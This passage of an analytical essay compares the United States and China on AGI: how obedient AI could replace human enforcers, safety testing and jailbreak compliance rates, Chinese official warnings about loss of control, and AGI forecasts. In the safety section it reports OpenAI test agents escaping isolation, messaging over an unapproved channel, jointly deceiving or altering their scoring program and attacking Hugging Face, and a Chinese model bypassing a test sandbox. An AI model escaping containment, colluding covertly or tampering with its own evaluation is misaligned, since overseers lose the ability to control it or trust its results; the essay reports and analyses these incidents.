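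Replacing human commanders with AI would change the odds that an order to crack down is obeyed. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 military units and each commander has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 12 percent of the time. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all respond to the order the same way, and whoever trained the model could have settled that response in advance.

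Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an example of where this could lead. Security agencies there already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Some Chinese advisers want to combine data nationally. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) describes a proposal by Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a think tank linked to China's intelligence services. His proposed AI network would merge information from state bodies and industries to monitor technological, financial and biological threats in real time, but it would also be very good at finding dissidents.

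The Party can also command the companies that build AI, so a Chinese laboratory that built AGI could hardly keep it from the state. When the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving China, he could not expect much help from a court or a newspaper.

It isn't clear that an American laboratory could refuse its government either. In June 2026 Washington made Anthropic withdraw access to its best models in a single evening. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li says that the Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the US Treasury secretary has pressed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle the government would choose. Zhou is a weak source on American policy, but the June order alone shows that Washington can act quickly. The difference is that Anthropic disputed the order in public and stayed in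 business.

### Unchecked power in any country

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list global tyranny under "a single unconstrained actor" among the dangers of advanced AI, without saying which country the actor would come from. The argument about enforcers supports leaving the country unspecified. Courts, elections and an army that swears loyalty to a constitution all depend on people who can refuse an order. An American president or chief executive with millions of obedient AI workers would need far fewer such people. The American committee in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* has this kind of power.

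The case for a democratic builder is therefore that an attempt by leaders to use AGI to stay in power would be less likely to succeed. American leaders who tried would have to get past institutions that China doesn't have, and one of these might stop them in time. This advantage is real, but it shrinks if the government gets AGI faster than Congress and the courts can react. It also depends on the institutions rather than on who is in office. Trusting the current president is not enough, because AI development that takes ten years will span at least three presidential terms.

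The advantage also looks smaller from abroad. People in India or Nigeria can't vote in American elections, and the June order cut off foreigners without much explanation. They might still prefer an American builder, because American voters and judges sometimes restrain what their government does overseas. But they would have good reason to prefer the fourth phase, in which each superpower has to worry about the other, over either having AGI alone.

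One possible remedy is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Forethought suggests a modest version of this, in which middle powers ask for military AI that obeys international law. Such training would restore something like the check provided by soldiers who refuse to shoot, provided that the government could not retrain the system.

### Safety practice compared

Another reason to prefer an American builder is that American laboratories seem more careful. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. None of the 13 had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Laboratories may run tests they don't publish, so this is better evidence about openness than about care.

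The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, gave models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

That DeepSeek model dates from May 2025, which is old for this field, but the gap had not closed by April 2026. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from that month, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about these weapons far less often than leading American models did. Anthropic competes with both Chinese companies and chose which results to cite, but a difference of 94 to 8 is too large to attribute to the choice of test.

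Even a model that answers only 8 percent of malicious requests is not very safe. If each request had an independent 8 percent chance of success, somebody who made ten would have a 57 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A low rate also gives little protection once a developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. A good part of the danger from Chinese models therefore comes from the decision to publish them, and a government that had built AGI for military use would probably reverse that decision.

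Refusal tests, which check whether a model helps people who mean harm, provide very little evidence about whether the model itself stays within its limits. The American record on that second question in 2026 is poor. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, found that the agents had run into difficult problems, traded information through an unapproved message channel, worked together on ways to deceive or alter the program that scored them, and eventually attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then isolated the models involved, paused some training and strengthened its network barriers, but METR's investigation did not assess whether these measures worked.

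The break-in does not show that AI is about to escape human control for good. Lianhe Zaobao points out that an AI system would also have to hold on to resources and stop people from intervening. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, AI systems at the time did not have all the abilities needed to do this.

A month later, in August, Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, or closed test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The newspaper also reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the work. A model that refuses most questions about hacking does well in a refusal test, but it can also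 refuse to help the victim of an attack.

These incidents can't show which country is more careful. The leading country tests the most capable systems, so it will tend to have the first serious accidents even if it takes more precautions. Qian similarly says in Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour than people at Chinese ones because American models are further ahead. She adds that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating how AI affects society. Neither explanation has much to do with one-party rule. Chinese laboratories might become more careful as they catch up if the gap in capability is the main reason, but they might reach the frontier with their present habits if culture matters more.

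Watson judges China's AI rules to be stricter than the American ones. Many of them concern what chatbots may say. But under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should also get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. A state that can command its firms for bad purposes can also make them take precautions if it decides that the danger is real.

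### What Chinese institutions say about catastrophe

Official documents suggest that Beijing takes the danger at least somewhat seriously. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reports. The 2026 edition, published in September, says AI is becoming more capable of deception. These frameworks carry considerable authority because the regulator that oversees AI companies backs them, but they are guidance, not law. Xi has more authority than anyone, and CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that he warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, a month before he said that AI must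 always remain under human control. Neither remark commits China to any particular measure.

*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further in mid-November, warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the study of where Chinese researchers work, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, so the article makes it easier for them to raise the subject. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slower development.

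A follow-up commentary on the *Qiushi* website, dated 27 November, is much milder. It repeats that AI must stay under human control and calls for red lines, but it also supports giving industry room to experiment. It recommends that international cooperation start with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Cooperating on these subjects is a reasonable way to build trust between governments, but it has almost nothing to do with an intelligence explosion.

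Meanwhile, Chinese companies are aiming for some of what the November article warned about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself) a very plain idea. His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may regard self-training as an ordinary way to save money and labour.

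Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls for slowing down. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He expects the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers, to fail for such a system. He says that making superintelligence safe for everyone will take international cooperation, even if building the first one might not.

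The interview, conducted by a *People's Daily* commentator, first appeared in that newspaper, the Party's main one, on 9 January 2026, so the Party was willing to let its members read that it is better to slow down a little. But this is a scientist's opinion, and *China Daily* added a note that the views might not be its own. In the English version, Zeng gives special responsibility to countries with advanced AI, which would include China. In the Chinese version (Peng and Zeng, 2026), he gives it especially to *developed* countries with advanced technology, and China officially calls itself a developing country.

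In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, met Western researchers in London and signed a joint statement on AI misuse. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, the statement warns that groups with little technical skill could have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. The signatories are eminent, but they can't bind their governments.

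Rong and Hu's military essay on AGI is older than most of these statements. It filled a page of *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, in January 2025. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who has held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. They use the English letters "AGI", which avoids the usual confusion with general-purpose AI. They argue that AGI would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons.

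Rong and Hu argue in their essay that AGI will deter an enemy much less if commanders don't let it fire weapons by itself, but that letting it do so means machines decide who lives and dies. They also doubt that better information would end wars. AGI might reduce miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident, and nobody has used it in war. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, and that China must learn to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI.

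The essay is evidence that senior military scholars had thought about losing control of AI and that the army's editors considered the subject suitable for publication, but it is not doctrine. Its English translator found no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing on AI has since moved on to procurement and practical uses of DeepSeek's models.

None of this has persuaded Beijing to slow down. CBS News reports that China's Foreign Ministry complained of "narratives of threat" after Amodei called for democracies to keep a large lead. One explanation is that, according to Watson, Party officials believe China suffered its century of humiliation because it missed the Industrial Revolution, and they do not want to miss the next one. American leaders have also refused to slow down for fear of a rival, so this reluctance doesn't distinguish the two systems either.

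### Who the humans in control are

Both governments want humans to stay in control of AI, but that goal doesn't specify which humans. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that the state's need to keep control of a vast and rapidly changing society shapes how China approaches AI. Chen, the security minister, wants China to keep AI firmly in its own hands, and for him that includes protecting the Party's rule. An AI system that always obeyed the Chinese government would satisfy him. It would remove the danger of a rogue AI, but it would also give the government the enforcers that Anthropic fears.

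Zeng instead wants a superintelligence to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, because he does not expect rules imposed from outside to hold. Such an AI might refuse to censor a protest or fire on protesters. That is hard to reconcile with the view, stated in the title of a July 2026 *Qiushi* commentary by the pseudonymous Wen Ping, that technology should always be a tool for people.

An American government would probably dislike such refusals too, but an American company could train them into a model before any official asked for it, and then defend them in Congress or in court. A Chinese company could try to train them in, but it would have no comparable place to defend them.

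## How Chinese and Western forecasts compare

Chinese and American leaders both say that humans must stay in control of AI, but they may expect different things from it. A government that thinks AGI is decades away, or that it could do no more than a very good office worker, has little reason to race for it. Forecasts from the two countries are difficult to compare because two people who give the same date for AGI can have different machines in mind or disagree about who will lead.

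### What people mean by AGI

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and regard it as one long-term goal among several (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

Many people in the West use the term "AGI" similarly, but some Western forecasters have a stricter definition. Kokotajlo's team means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A system could replace many office workers and still fall well short of that, so a Chinese executive who promises AGI soon may mean a less capable system than an American forecaster who gives the same date.

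Graylin thinks this difference may lead each side to misunderstand the other. A possible example comes from June 2026, when Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, which Semafor explained as AI that exceeds human capabilities. If DeepSeek uses "AGI" in the sense Graylin heard in Shanghai, Semafor's explanation made the project sound much more ambitious than DeepSeek intended.

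The modest definition of AGI is common in China, but not all developers there share it. Several of them spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates their discussion. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that AGI is about solving the rare problems that users can't get help with anywhere else. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin quoted his company's chatbot as saying that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Alibaba's chief executive calls superintelligence the ultimate goal.

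### When they expect it

The best-known comparison of national expectations, now ten years old, comes from a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports responses from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave it an even chance of arriving within 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America within 74. The medians were 28 years (2044) for China and 76 years (2092) for the United States.

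Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia. Their answers therefore don't show what people inside the Chinese AI programme believed. The gap between the regions also depended heavily on the question.

| What machines would be able to do | Asia (years from 2016) | North America (years from 2016) | Gap |
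|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 169 | 64 |
| AI researcher's job | 109 | 124 | 15 |
| Surgeon's job | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 11 | Under 1 |

Asian respondents apparently expected machines to do every task by 2046 but not to replace AI researchers until 2125. These two forecasts contradict each other, and the North American answers have the same problem. The regions were much closer on particular jobs than on the two broad questions, so part of the 44-year gap may come from how people answer vague questions. For the job of AI researcher, Europeans gave an earlier date than Asians did.

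Later surveys suggest that such answers are unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included 49 people who had answered the same question in 2016. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. By 2023 AI researchers were forecasting much earlier dates, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) finds that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The gap between regions has probably shrunk, but by less than the fall from 44 to 11 years suggests, because the 44-year gap was between Asia and North America alone, while the 11-year gap is between Asia and all other regions combined.

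Chinese and Western AI developers now give similar dates. A dialogue at Fudan University with Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese company 01.AI, produced a forecast of AI capable of 90 percent of human tasks within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. The 90 percent milestone is easier to reach than the one in the survey, since the last tenth of human tasks could take much longer than the rest.

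Most of the influential Chinese policy advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in September 2025 were more doubtful. A person's job may therefore be a better guide to their forecast than their nationality. Developers, Lee and Anthropic alike, also have a commercial reason to say that their product will soon change the world.

The AI Futures Project, an American group, has changed its own forecast by more than the difference between Lee's and Anthropic's. In early 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave 2029 as Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding, and the early 2030s as Lifland's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at three-quarters of the speed in *AI 2027*. In November, the group titled its next update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027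 After All* (2026). Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown governments might impose.

### Who they expect to lead

At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (2029 to 2031). Lin called this a dangerous question, saying that speakers at such an event aren't supposed to be discouraging. He then estimated 20 percent and said even this was very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* and other news reports put his estimate at less than 20 percent, but both English transcripts, one of them Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), give it as 20 percent.

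Lin's main reason was compute. He said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into research on next-generation models, while Alibaba uses most of its own to meet existing commitments. He hoped that scarcity might push Chinese engineers to design models and chips together, but he had already missed one chance. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team, which would need three years to produce a new chip, asked him whether AI models would still use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by then. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later the models still used transformers, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

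Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned in his speech that "our gap might still be widening". He thought China's success with open models made its developers feel better than they should, since most American models are closed. He gave no probability that China would lead, but he hoped a younger generation willing to take risks could change things if the government gave it more room to innovate.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent was the most hopeful. He called the probability "quite high", without giving a number, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they have done with electric cars. But he attached several conditions:

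- China has to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and build up the software that goes with its chips.
- Its AI companies need business customers who will pay for the best models, either at home or abroad.
- More of its researchers have to work on ideas that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

Yao considered the last condition the most important. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, he named OpenAI, his former employer. His optimism therefore seems to be mostly about how well China can follow, which it could do without ever taking the lead. Yang Qiang, a Hong Kong professor on the panel, was also hopeful, but about applications. He pointed out that the internet began in the United States but China still produced WeChat. China could repeat that success with AI even if American companies kept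 the best models.

The speakers had reasons both to overstate and to understate China's chances. A Beijing audience presumably wanted to hear that China would win, which makes Lin's low estimate more believable. But the moderator ended by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI, and a pessimistic forecast supports that case.

Some American forecasters have been more confident in China than Lin is. In 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that with weak chip controls, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to nearly nothing by 2030. If the two countries were level, the chance that a Chinese company was in front would presumably be well above one in five. The project still expected the United States to win, because it placed the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, before China could make enough chips of its own. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence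 explosion came in the 2030s.

Yao's condition about lithography leads to a similar conclusion. Graylin's Chinese contacts think a usable domestic version of the most advanced machines is about five years away. That means around 2031, the end of the period the moderator asked about, and factories would then need time to make chips in large numbers. Anyone who expects AGI before 2030, whatever their country, therefore has a strong reason to expect an American company to build it.

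Chinese and Western forecasts nearly agree on the narrower question of when a Chinese or open-source model will match Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026. In April, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, had on average expected an open-source model of that level on 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would match Fable, the public version of Mythos, by March 2027. These predictions use different thresholds, so a difference of a few months between them means little.

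Tang's boast to Musk also fits his January warning better than it first appears to. Mythos Preview dates from April, so matching it in December would put China eight months behind, slightly more than its average lag.

### Sudden or gradual change

The clearest disagreement is about what happens once AI helps to build its successors. Yao told the summit that this was already happening, and gave the example of Claude writing 95 percent of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change instead of a sudden leap. He also thought developers had not worked out what a self-improving system would have to do to convince people, such as make money as a trader or solve a scientific problem that humans could not.

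Lin said that technical progress feels explosive to the public but linear to the people doing the work, even in the case of ChatGPT. He suggested that training AI might become routine work, in which case automating it would not require a major advance in self-learning. But he worried about AI that acts on its own initiative. According to Geopolitechs, he was more afraid of models doing the wrong thing than saying it, and gave the example of an AI throwing a bomb into a conference hall.

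Chinese companies have since become more open about wanting such systems, as jacquesthibs found at Zhipu and Tencent. Yao, Tencent's chief AI scientist, calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea, but someone who expects gradual change could easily say the same. Judging by the medians they gave in early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect recursive self-improvement to lead from automated coding to superintelligence in about one or two years.

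Some forecasters outside China also expect gradual change. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 10 percent. Forecasters who expected an intelligence explosion were a minority in the field then, and American laboratories have moved towards that view faster than Chinese ones have. If Chinese leaders share Yao's view, a six-month lag would worry them less than it would an American official who has read *AI 2027*.

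### What Chinese readers saw of *AI 2027*

Chinese readers often got a different version of that scenario. Shortly after its publication in April 2025, researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms, microblogs and personal blogs for responses, and used an AI search tool to find more. They examined nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April.

The most prominent Chinese coverage of AI 2027 was an article that appeared on WeChat and then on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its summary of the timeline left out China but included the arrival of AGI in July 2027 and the claim that humans might have only months left to control their future. A writer on Tencent News also dropped the rivalry between the US and China but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, joking that it had woken up ahead of schedule. On the video site Bilibili, somebody posted the first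 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The excerpt stopped before the parts on the race with China, nationalisation and misalignment.

Smaller outlets wrote more freely. One blogger covered the theft of American models and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but referred to China by a nickname. Another included the theft and Taiwan but labelled the scenario science fiction, and the post had 24 views two weeks later. The largest audience by far was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a discussion drew about 155,000 views. Many users there complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

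These cuts are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about AGI. An author worried about losing an account, a cautious editor or an official could each have removed the same passages. The original website remained accessible in China without special software, but that may mean only that censors saw no risk of protests. Nine items from four days can't represent Chinese opinion, and they weren't independent, since several made the same mistake of giving the scenario's length as 76 pages instead of 71. The large news sites left out Chinese politics but published the idea that superintelligence might take over the world.

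### China in 2026, predicted and real

*AI 2027* was unusually specific about what China would do by the middle of 2026, so it is possible to check.

| | Expected by mid-2026 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official recognition of AGI | The leadership commits fully to the race | The Five-Year Plan tells officials to "explore" paths to general AI; *Qiushi* warns of an intelligence explosion |
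| Control of companies | The state starts to nationalise AI research | No known nationalisation, but the state owns part of DeepSeek |
| Pooled chips | Almost half of China's AI compute works for one collective | A national network shares out spare capacity among many users |
| Share of the world's AI compute | About 12 percent | Perhaps similar, but estimates vary |
| Lag behind the best American models | About six months | Four to seven months on most measures |

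The biggest miss was the prediction that China would "wake up". In August, Kokotajlo's team acknowledged that this didn't seem to have happened, saying they weren't China experts but would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects. Their starting point, a leader who preferred factories to software, has held up better, since it is fairly close to the priorities of AI Plus.

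The prediction may be early rather than wrong, because progress in AI is what alarms the Party in the scenario. The scenario reaches that point in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. If real progress runs at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, reaching the same point takes 20 months, until December 2026. At 65 percent, the team's estimate at the start of the year, it would take until March 2027. So the delay alone is not strong evidence against the forecast. But so far the Party has used its strongest language to warn about the danger of an intelligence explosion, and it has not ordered an effort to win one.

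State involvement is growing in ways the scenario didn't describe. Graylin reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could hurt them there. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. Perhaps they didn't know about the plan, or officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than it sounded.

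A Chinese model as good as Mythos could force Beijing to decide whether and how to release it. ChinaTalk imagines that Beijing might let the company publish the model as usual, give it first to ministries and trusted firms, or keep it secret. Secrecy would look most like the China of *AI 2027*, although the state could keep a model secret without merging its laboratories.

The forecast for China's share of world compute is harder to judge. Kokotajlo's team still considers 12 percent reasonable, but says it lacks a good sense of the real number and has too little data to grade its prediction for the largest Chinese company. By CSIS's count, China has about a third as many chips as the United States. If the American share of world compute is still about 75 percent, a Chinese share of 12 percent would mean that the average Chinese chip is half as powerful as the average American one, which is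 plausible.

The forecast that Chinese models would lag by six months was a good one. In August, Kokotajlo's team measured a lag of about four months on Epoch's index but thought the real lag was longer. Mythos Preview was then four months old, and no Chinese model seemed to have matched it.

The reasoning behind the forecast has been less accurate. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool most of its chips in one national effort from 2026, which would let it stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028 with a fifth of the compute. China has stayed about that close without pooling its chips. Its laboratories rent chips abroad and learn from American models through distillation. The scenario's list of Chinese sources of compute for mid-2026 omits rented chips. Western forecasters thus expected the Chinese state to do more than it has, and they underestimated Chinese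 companies. The Centre for Future Generations also underestimated the companies in its Big AI scenario.
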